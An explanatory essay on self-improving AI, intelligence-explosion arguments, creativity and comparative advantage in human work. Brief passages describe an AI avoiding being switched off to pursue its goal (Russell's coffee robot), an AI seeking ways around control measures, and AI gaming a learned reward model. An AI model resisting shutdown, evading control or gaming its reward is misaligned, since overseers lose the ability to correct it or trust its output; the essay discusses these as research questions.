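# Self-improving AI and human comparative advantage in creative and intellectual work

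## What self-improving AI and comparative advantage mean

A self-improving AI is a system that does the research and engineering that produces its own better successors. Nobody has built one that does all of this work alone, though AI companies already give their systems a growing share of it. The prospect raises the questions of whether such a system would become better than people at creative and intellectual work, from writing novels to proving theorems, and what people could still sell if it did. Economists have had a reply to the second question for two hundred years in the principle of comparative advantage, by which two producers can both gain from dividing up the work even when one of them is better at all of it. Much of the dispute about AI and human work is over how far this principle applies, and some of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

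### Self-improvement, AGI and compute

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes complete self-improvement as AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Claude writes most of the company's new code and runs experiments that staff specify, while people still decide which problems matter and which results to trust.

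The idea of self-improving AI dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase has come to mean self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. This is a stronger claim than self-improvement alone, because a system could build a better successor, and that successor a better one still, while each improvement was smaller and took longer than the last.

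A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in virtually every intellectual field, which is close to Good's machine. Some writers include self-improvement in the definition. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a study of wages and growth, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo describes superintelligence as AI that improves itself until its intelligence far exceeds the human level. The two ideas are better kept separate, because people disagree about whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

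Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no single accepted definition either. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines it in terms of cognitive work, meaning anything people can do with their minds, and brings in robots through a separate assumption. Under Restrepo's broader definition, AGI can do all the work that people do, including physical work, given enough computing power. For each kind of work, he considers how much computing power is needed to replicate what a person does in a unit of time. That amount is infinite while nobody knows how to automate the work, and AGI has arrived once it is finite for every kind of work.

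The computing power an AI system needs for a job can be finite but still enormous, so Restrepo distinguishes what AGI could do from what people would actually use it to do. For example, an AI system might be able to replace a therapist but need so much computing power that its owner would rather use that power for something else.

That computing power is usually called compute, meaning the capacity available to run or train AI. Restrepo measures it as the number of calculations that all the economy's chips and data centres can perform in a given time. He cites estimates of about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second for the world's computers and between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> for one human brain. Taken at face value, these estimates put the world's computers on a par with between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. That range is too wide for the ratio to be relied on heavily, and the estimate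 of computer capacity dates from 2023. The more important point for the economics is that compute is finite at any given moment, so whatever is used for one job is unavailable for another.

### What counts as creative work

Good also wrote that machines had the advantage in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and that people had the advantage in imagination. Testing this claim requires some idea of what imagination produces.

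The most widely used account of creativity comes from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines it as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. "Ideas" here include theories, jokes, sculptures and jet engines. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new in history. *Creativity in a Nutshell*, also by Boden, gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She has done something creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. A patent examiner, however, needs to know whether anyone has had the idea before.

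Boden distinguishes three ways in which people arrive at such ideas.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. A computer can easily produce combinations, but finding the ones worth keeping is difficult because their value depends on a link between the ideas that other people can recognise. In 2009 Boden judged this the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because no program had anything like an ordinary adult's store of knowledge. That was before large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, which learn from vast quantities of human writing, so her ranking needs fresh evidence.

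Exploratory creativity works inside an existing style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. The space has rules, often unwritten, and the explorer looks for what they allow. Boden compares this to a driver leaving the motorway for a side road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. A poet who writes a new limerick is exploring in this sense, and Boden says most professional artists and scientists, including Mozart, do the same most of the time.

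Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring. The existing rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms excluded this idea. By dropping that rule, Kekulé opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

Boden admits that the border between exploring a space and transforming it is blurred, because any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was impossible before. She suggests counting small tweaks as exploration and judging larger changes case by case. The claim that AI can explore but never transform therefore depends partly on a judgement about how deep a change must be to count as transformation. Boden also treats creativity as a matter of degree, and she sets aside as philosophical the question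 of whether a computer could "really" be creative. We can compare AI's work with people's by looking at what the system produces, without answering that question.

Intellectual work is a broader category than creative work. It includes editing a manuscript, checking a proof or reading a scan, where the aim is usually accuracy and novelty may be unwelcome.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

One producer has an absolute advantage over another if it can make more of something from the same input, such as an hour of work. Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up by using a resource one way. The producer with the lower opportunity cost for a task has the comparative advantage, even if the other is better at the task.

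A 2026 article from Econlib, an economics website, illustrates the difference between absolute and comparative advantage with a weaver's workshop in Lancashire around 1800. The master weaver is faster than the apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because the master's time is worth far more at the loom.

David Ricardo set out the principle in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy. Earlier writers had seen trade mainly as an outlet for surplus goods. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations*, credited Ricardo with replacing that view with an exact account of what countries gain. Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. In England, the cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year and the wine would take 120. In Portugal, the wine takes 80 men and the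 cloth would take 90. Portugal needs less labour for both goods but still gains by buying English cloth. It trades wine made by 80 men for cloth that would have taken 90 of its own men to make, saving the work of 10. England trades cloth made by 100 men for wine that would have taken 120, saving the work of 20.

Readers often forget that Ricardo assumed capital and labour do not move freely between countries. If they did, he wrote, having Portugal make both goods would be even better for England's capitalists and for consumers in both countries. He believed this did not happen because most people disliked sending their money abroad or moving there themselves.

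Many writers use "comparative advantage" more loosely, to mean whatever humans are better at. Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people understand it that way when they first hear it. Anthropic calls research taste and judgement an area of human comparative advantage "for now", and its evidence is that Claude still does worse at choosing goals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the phrase for the work left to people in its economic model, such as setting direction, verifying AI output and carrying legal liability.

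This looser usage does little harm while people and AI are each better at something. If people are better than AI at judgement and worse at coding, judgement is both their absolute and their comparative advantage. The two meanings differ only when AI is better at everything, because people then have no absolute advantage but can still have a comparative one. A writer who predicts that AI will take away humanity's "comparative advantage" may only mean that AI will overtake people at the last task where they lead.

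### A worked example

Suppose an AI system and a person each have 10 hours to work. In an hour, the AI can make 10 designs or edit 100 pages, while the person can make 1 design or edit 50 pages. The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks because it designs ten times as fast as the person and edits twice as fast.

The AI's opportunity cost for one design is the 10 pages it could have edited in those six minutes. The person's is the 50 pages they could have edited in the hour a design takes them. Because the AI gives up less editing per design, it has the comparative advantage in design, and the person has it in editing.

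| How they spend their time | AI's hours | Person's hours | Designs | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split their time equally | 5 designing, 5 editing | 5 designing, 5 editing | 55 | 750 |
| The person only edits | 7.5 designing, 2.5 editing | 10 editing | 75 | 750 |
| The person does nothing | 2.5 designing, 7.5 editing | none | 25 | 750 |

Moving the person to full-time editing produces 20 more designs and the same number of edited pages. The person makes 5 fewer designs and edits 250 more pages. That frees 2.5 hours of the AI's time, which it uses to make 25 more designs.

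The AI still does some editing. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's argument doesn't say each side should stick to one thing, though people sometimes read it that way. In the original two-country example, at least one side specialises, but a producer with large enough resources will make both goods.

What does the person earn? Suppose the AI's owner pays in designs. An hour of the person's editing yields 50 pages. Working alone, the person could have spent that hour making 1 design, so any offer below 1 is worse than no deal. The owner, for their part, could have the AI edit the same 50 pages in half an hour. In that half-hour the AI could make 5 designs, so the owner loses by paying more than 5. The wage therefore lies between 1 and 5 designs an hour, and the upper limit is exactly the value of the AI time that the person saves. The last row of the table confirms it: without the person's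 10 hours the total falls by 50 designs, or 5 for each hour. (Restrepo derives a general wage ceiling from the same reasoning, with compute in place of the half-hour.)

Comparative advantage guarantees a range for the wage here but doesn't determine where in that range it falls, as the Econlib article also stresses. If several owners competed for the person's time, and each had an AI that still spent part of its day editing, they would bid the wage up towards 5. A single owner with many editors to choose from could pay little more than 1.

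The range also moves as the AI changes. Suppose its editing speed rises to 500 pages an hour while its design speed stays at 10. It can then edit the person's 50 pages in six minutes, the time it needs for one design. The upper limit drops to 1, the same as the lower one, and there is nothing to gain from trading. At 1,000 pages an hour, the AI gives up 100 pages of editing for each design, and the person gives up only 50, so the person should design, despite being ten times slower at it. Smith writes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something, which is true unless the opportunity costs are exactly equal. But that task can change quickly, and the gain from trading may be tiny.

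The arithmetic rests on four assumptions:

- There is a fixed amount of each producer. The AI has 10 hours and the owner cannot simply start up a second copy to do the editing. Ricardo made the matching assumption when he kept capital and labour at home. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, and for AI he takes it to be compute.
- Ownership is secure. The person owns their own working time and keeps the designs they receive as pay, and the AI's owner gets the pages by paying for them.
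- Trade costs nothing. Nobody spends time explaining the job or checking the result, and the person's pages are as good as the AI's. If checking 50 pages took the AI half an hour, the person's work would save it no time at all.
- Either side can refuse. The lower limit of 1 design exists only because the person can turn down a bad offer and go back to working alone, with the tools and materials to do so.

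## The case that self-improving AI would surpass people at intellectual and creative work

The increase in the AI's editing speed was an assumption in the worked example. People who expect AI to surpass humans at all intellectual work expect such increases to continue because, as Good pointed out, building AI is itself intellectual work.

### Good's argument

Good was making this argument before 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted an "explosion" and said that people would then no longer need to work.

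In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how AI might come to surpass people. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought was the main difficulty. For many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected science to advance faster than it ever had.

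Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in 1978. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) estimated that it would arrive by the end of the century. He badly underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but that mistake has little bearing on what would happen once someone built it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good left implicit. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be, so Good went too far in writing that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

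Good called his machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Santa Clara University reproduces the full sentence on a page about superintelligent machines, but many writers leave out the condition. The condition affects whether people would benefit from the machine, but it doesn't weaken the prediction that the machine would outperform them.

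### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. In simplified form they are:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person, probably within centuries.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow within decades.
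3. If that happens, AI far beyond any person will follow, again within decades. By "far beyond" Chalmers means at least as far as the most intelligent person is beyond a mouse.

He calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Each applies only if nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities, as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could.

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The brain is a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to produce it faster. Both arguments require that an artificial system can replicate everything the brain does. They don't require the system to be conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence here purely by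 behaviour.

The extension premise requires that people can easily improve the method that first produces human-level AI so that it produces better AI. Chalmers calls such a method extendible, and some methods are not. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction wouldn't produce geniuses. Similarly, a more exact simulation of an average brain would still be an average brain. Chalmers finds machine learning more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

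Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which helps his case. However, they learn largely from human writing, and a system that only imitated people might stall near the best of what it imitated. To get such a system well past the human level, engineers would need a way to tell it when it had done better than its examples. The board game Go provides one, as the match described below shows.

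The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. If each gain were instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain would never exceed about 21%. How gains change across generations in real AI research has to be measured.

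Chalmers thinks proportionality is plausible because small differences in ability among people already make large differences to what they design. He notes that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing also had colleagues, funding and a great deal of earlier mathematics to work from, so it's hard to know how much of the difference came from his ability.

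The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. The same series of machines can improve explosively on one scale and slowly on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts this and says the argument only matters for scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. "100 times as intelligent" has no clear ordinary meaning, so the 49 generations should be read as an illustration of compounding, not a forecast.

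He concluded that there is at least a reasonable initial case for an explosion, and that if anything prevented it, the most likely cause would be motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might not build successors. Good had written in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but that its owners could get around the problem by letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger.

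### Thought as an investment

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, recast the proportionality thesis in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which an AI system uses its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more computing power. These let it think more and better, and it can use that added thinking to improve itself again. The outcome depends on how much each round adds.

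He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it's above 1. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicist Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down.

The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, when other products of the reaction broke down. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So how soon a return arrives matters as well as its size. An AI system that rewrites its own software could reinvest the gain almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory would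 have to wait for it to be built.

Yudkowsky uses the uranium example to illustrate a range of cases, which have very different consequences for human work. He doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. One difference he mentions is that an AI system with a goal may look for a way around an obstacle, which uranium can't do when somebody inserts a control rod.

- **Returns below 1.** Extra computing power buys very little extra achievement. Engineers could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it wouldn't be worth the cost, because people are cheaper. Most highly skilled intellectual work stays with people.
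- **Returns slightly above 1.** AI takes over a growing share of the world's intellectual work as it gets cheaper. Economic growth speeds up gradually, and no single system pulls far ahead of the rest of the economy.
- **Prompt returns well above 1.** One system improves itself so quickly that it leaves people and other systems behind before they can react.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI's growth to be much steeper than humanity's. People invented agriculture, science and computers, but they could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent. He also points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve. He admits that this is a great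 simplification. It's also evidence about natural selection, and engineers may run into different difficulties.

AI could surpass people at intellectual work without an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, separates the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity such as intelligence, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. To surpass people, AI needs only to improve far enough, and gradual progress over several decades would achieve that just as surely, though it would give people longer to adjust.

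### Three forms of superintelligence

The arguments so far treat intelligence as one quantity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a system could have far more of it than people do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and suits jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks any of these could eventually build the others, so it may not matter much which comes first.

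His reasons for thinking machines could reach these forms mostly concern hardware and copying. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at no more than 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. A person can hold only four or five items in working memory, and the skull limits the brain's size.

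The speed ratio of ten million overstates the advantage of processors over neurons, because one processor cycle does much less than one neuron firing. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a later book, considers the possibility that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural event. On Bostrom's figures, that would still leave a ratio of 10,000. But component speed is a poor guide to how well a system thinks, because a poor algorithm gives poor answers however fast the processor runs it.

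The ease of copying digital minds may matter more. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, while anyone with enough hardware could quickly copy a digital mind, including everything it had learned. Bostrom adds that a billion copies of a program could pool their memories every hour, so that each would know what the others had just learned. He cautions that this works only if they store knowledge in a compatible form.

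Copying would also help a system improve itself. It could make thousands of slightly different versions of itself, test them and keep the best, which nobody can do with a human brain. Better software can also bring large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

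Adding minds or processors has limits, however. Sotala gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors complete the whole job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, 1,000 processors finish it only 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can finish it more than 10 times as fast. People often use the extra processors to tackle a bigger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. Sotala thinks that extra parallel power might work like a larger working memory.

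In creative work, it is also doubtful that greater numbers would bring proportionally greater achievement. One reader commenting on the *Superintelligence 5* guide noted that the world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in the 18th and 19th centuries, yet nobody can name 1,000 Mozarts. He thought that audiences and colleagues can only notice so much work, so extra talent goes unrecognised. Another reader thought that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Neither had the evidence to settle the question, but either explanation, if true, would limit what a billion artificial composers could achieve.

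### Whether creativity is exempt

Good's claim about intellectual activities covers creative ones, though he allowed in the 1962 essay that machines might have a ceiling. In that case they would write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. The book's editor was more doubtful, suggesting in a note that in some very hard fields human scientists might get useful clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language.

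It's hard to see why creativity should be beyond AI in principle. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates his book of the same name, observes that every invention, theory and philosophical idea so far has come from human brains. If the brain is a physical system that other systems can replicate, as Chalmers's equivalence premise holds, then they can replicate its creative abilities too. Anyone who accepts human-level AI but exempts creativity has to explain what brains do differently when they are being creative.

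None of Boden's three kinds of creativity is an obvious candidate for a lasting human advantage. In combinational creativity, machines benefit from better memory, and the lack of general knowledge that limited programs in 2009 is much less of a problem for language models. The editor's objection has some force here, since no model has fallen asleep or knitted a sleeve. But a model can learn from millions of descriptions of both, and it only needs to find a comparison that works for readers.

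Exploratory creativity is a search within a style or theory, and speed and memory help with any search.

Even in transformational creativity, which looks like the most promising exception, a program can vary the rules that seem to limit it. Once a chemist has written down the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, a program could easily drop it, and then do the same with thousands of others. Almost all the results would be nonsense, and Kekulé's achievement was to find one worth keeping. So in each kind of creativity, the main difficulty is judging ideas rather than producing them.

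A narrower objection is that even if all this is true, self-improvement would not make AI more creative. Chalmers discusses a general form of this problem. If programming ability grows because better programmers can build better programmers, other abilities will grow with it only if they are connected to programming. He regards that connection as an open question for each ability, and finds it easier to believe in for science than for happiness. But he adds that the connection can be indirect, since a system that was bad at poetry might still be able to design one that was good at it.

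Another reply applies to science. Designing better AI takes new ideas as well as code, and at some point the easy adjustments run out. If AI couldn't supply those ideas, self-improvement would have to wait for people to have them. So a critic who grants that AI could improve itself all the way to superintelligence has already granted that it can be creative in at least one science. This argument doesn't extend to novels or music, because AI research doesn't need them.

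### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine doing something original comes from Go. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had trained one neural network on strong players' games to predict which moves a person would consider. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who was likely to win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo looked ahead along the more promising lines of play and used these estimates to choose between them.

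On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, at a stage when players normally prefer the third or fourth. Professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a person would play there at about 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to the program the year before, called it "not a human move". The move proved excellent, and AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1. Lee won the fourth game after an equally unexpected move of his own, so people could still play original moves too.

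In Go, at least, imitating people did not limit how well a system could play. AlphaGo started from human games but played a move that human players would have rejected, because its search and its estimates of who was winning outweighed its prediction of what a person would do. The following year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules and self-play alone, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

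In Boden's terms the move was exploratory, because the rules of Go stayed the same. One could also call it transformational, because it broke an unwritten rule about where stones belong early in the game and slightly changed the human style of play. Her distinction is blurry enough to allow either reading.

A sceptic can reply that Go is a special case. Its rules determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and get a reliable verdict on each one with very little computation. No such rules determine whether a novel is good, or whether a scientific theory is good when it is first proposed, and the criteria for a good theory can change along with the theory. If the hard part of creativity is judgement, then Go does not test it.

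One way to supply the missing verdict is to find a test. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if somebody writes it in a formal language, and engineers can run a program or build a bridge model to see whether it works. Even a transformational idea may be testable. Kekulé's ring implied that swapping one of benzene's hydrogen atoms for something else should give the same compound whichever hydrogen was replaced, and chemists had only ever found one version of each such compound. But laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and a proof checker can't show whether a theorem is important or dull.

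The other way is to learn human judgement. Developers ask people which of two poems or answers they prefer, and repeat this many thousands of times. They train a model to predict these choices, then train the AI system to produce work that the model rates highly. Companies already use this method to make chatbots more helpful. A known weakness is that the AI may find work that gets a high rating without being good, because the model only approximates what people think. The model also learns from existing tastes, so it may give low ratings to work that would change those tastes.

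So the reply to the sceptic is strong for mathematics and programming, reasonable for experimental science and weakest for art that breaks with current taste. Human artists have no score to measure such work by either. They rely on their own judgement and then wait, sometimes for decades, to see how audiences respond. An AI system could do the same, but its speed would help little because audiences would take just as long to respond.

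## The case that intelligence alone does not decide success or survival

Critics of the intelligence explosion think that most achievements, like an artist's success with audiences, depend on something outside the mind. They can accept everything Good and Chalmers wrote about how far machine intelligence might grow and still doubt that such machines would achieve more than people or displace them. Their reasons concern culture, ambition, experiments and control, and some are much better than others.

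### Culture and single minds

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not especially good at surviving on intelligence alone. He cites the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but prepared it in a way that made it safe to live on. The explorers copied the flour but skipped some of the steps. On Henrich's account, they grew weaker while eating their fill, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Nobody there knew the chemistry, but the Yandruwandha had a method built up over generations, which three resourceful men couldn't work out in time.

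Henrich makes the general point with two imaginary tribes. A member of the Geniuses has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention alone during a lifetime, and a member of the Butterflies has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But each Genius has only one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten, and a friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. If *a* is the chance of inventing it alone and *n* is the number of friends, the share *p* of the tribe that ends up with the invention satisfies

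*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *p*/2)<sup>*n*</sup>).

The value of *p* is about 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, so being well connected matters more here than being a hundred times as inventive.

This is a good argument against a lone artificial genius, but not against many copies of an AI system that share what they learn. The copies could have the Geniuses' inventiveness and the Butterflies' ten friends. The formula again gives about 99.9%, and the invention appears much sooner. In a tribe of 100, the Butterflies would come up with it about once in ten generations, while a tribe with both advantages would have ten inventors in every generation. Copies of one model may think too much alike to benefit fully, because a culture also grows by combining different people's ideas. Still, Henrich's theory gives more reason to expect a large population of AI systems to do well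 than to fail.

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, there is no such thing as general intelligence, our environment rather than our brain is what currently holds us back, and most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He also thought that intelligence depends on having a particular body. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he writes that the human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes that follow objects. (His claim that progress would stay linear is a separate one, about self-improvement itself.)

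Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee" and added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to people in 1517.

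People in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference between them supports Chollet's view. But the difference between people and chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky's, because culture doesn't help an animal that can't absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. She lived in the same home and received the same attention for nine months, but never learned to speak.

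So success takes both a capable mind and a culture to learn from. Language models are trained on human writing, which gives them much of the culture that Chollet thought an isolated machine would not have. They lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular hospital or factory really works.

### Ambition and power

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea that a very intelligent machine would want to take over. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and points out that the goal has to come from somewhere else. People often combine intelligence with a desire to dominate because they evolved both through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers designing a machine don't need to include a desire to dominate.

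The most intelligent people are not usually the ones in charge. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) compared the test scores of more than a million Swedish men at military enlistment with their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which is good but not exceptional, and millions of people who score higher never run a large company.

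That finding is weak evidence about machines far outside the human range. The gap in intelligence between a chief executive and a cleverer employee is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee. Enlistment tests also measure only some mental abilities. In the debate about superintelligence, "intelligence" usually includes planning, reading other people and persuading them, which are mental abilities as much as algebra is. A brilliant physicist who can't win over a committee is therefore no counterexample to a prediction about a system that would be better at both physics and persuasion.

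However, if "intelligence" covers every ability that helps people succeed, then intelligence brings success by definition. Anyone who uses the word this broadly has to show that AI will get better at each of these abilities, and can't infer it from high scores in mathematics.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to dominate, but the usual reply is that a system can have reason to seek power without one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is. Money, access and computing power are similarly useful for most goals. The argument applies more strongly to a system that pursues an open-ended goal for months than to a program that translates a page and stops, which has little use for power.

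A machine's motives matter less for human work than for human safety. A translation system with no ambition can still replace a translator if its owner wants to save money.

### Waiting for the outside world

Even a well-motivated genius has to wait for experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagines millions of copies of an AI system more able than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He asks what else they would need in order to get results, and lists five limiting factors:

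- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and hardware takes time to build and run.
- Some data don't exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors usually grow so fast that a much better mind could see only a little further ahead.
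- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both worked.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

These factors can greatly reduce the value of fast thinking, much as Amdahl's law limits the value of extra processors. If a drug takes ten years to develop and trials take six of them, an AI system that did all the thinking instantly would make development only 1.7 times as fast.

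Amodei nevertheless expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He argues that intelligence makes it possible to get around many of these limits over time. Better experiments need fewer rounds, and a drug that works very well needs a shorter trial than one that barely works. He also thinks the time people take to come up with ideas causes more of the delay than it seems to. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but they took about another 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. The forecast is optimistic and comes from someone who sells AI, but it does take into account the obstacles he lists.

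*AI as normal technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is pessimistic about AI getting around the limits that real-world testing places on its improvement. DeepMind's AlphaZero took hours to reach a superhuman level at board games by playing itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets them collect better data, but this took more than two decades because companies could safely expand the tests only a little at a time.

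Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example from medicine. The software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to keep limiting experiments on people and institutions, and they think societies should. In a follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI system can't remove such limits by redesigning itself.

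All of this is evidence against sudden transformation, but much weaker evidence against AI surpassing people, because human biologists also have to wait for cells to grow. If two researchers share one slow laboratory, the one who chooses better experiments still gets further. Delays do leave work for people in running trials, supplying data and giving permission, but that doesn't mean people are better scientists than AI.

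### Capability without power

The essay's more distinctive argument is about power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone is the more intelligent of the two.

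The comparison with a person using AI works when the person contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They think few real-world tasks are like this, because people's main handicap is speed and most work doesn't reward extreme speed. If many more tasks turned out to resemble chess, a person using AI for them would just approve what the AI proposes.

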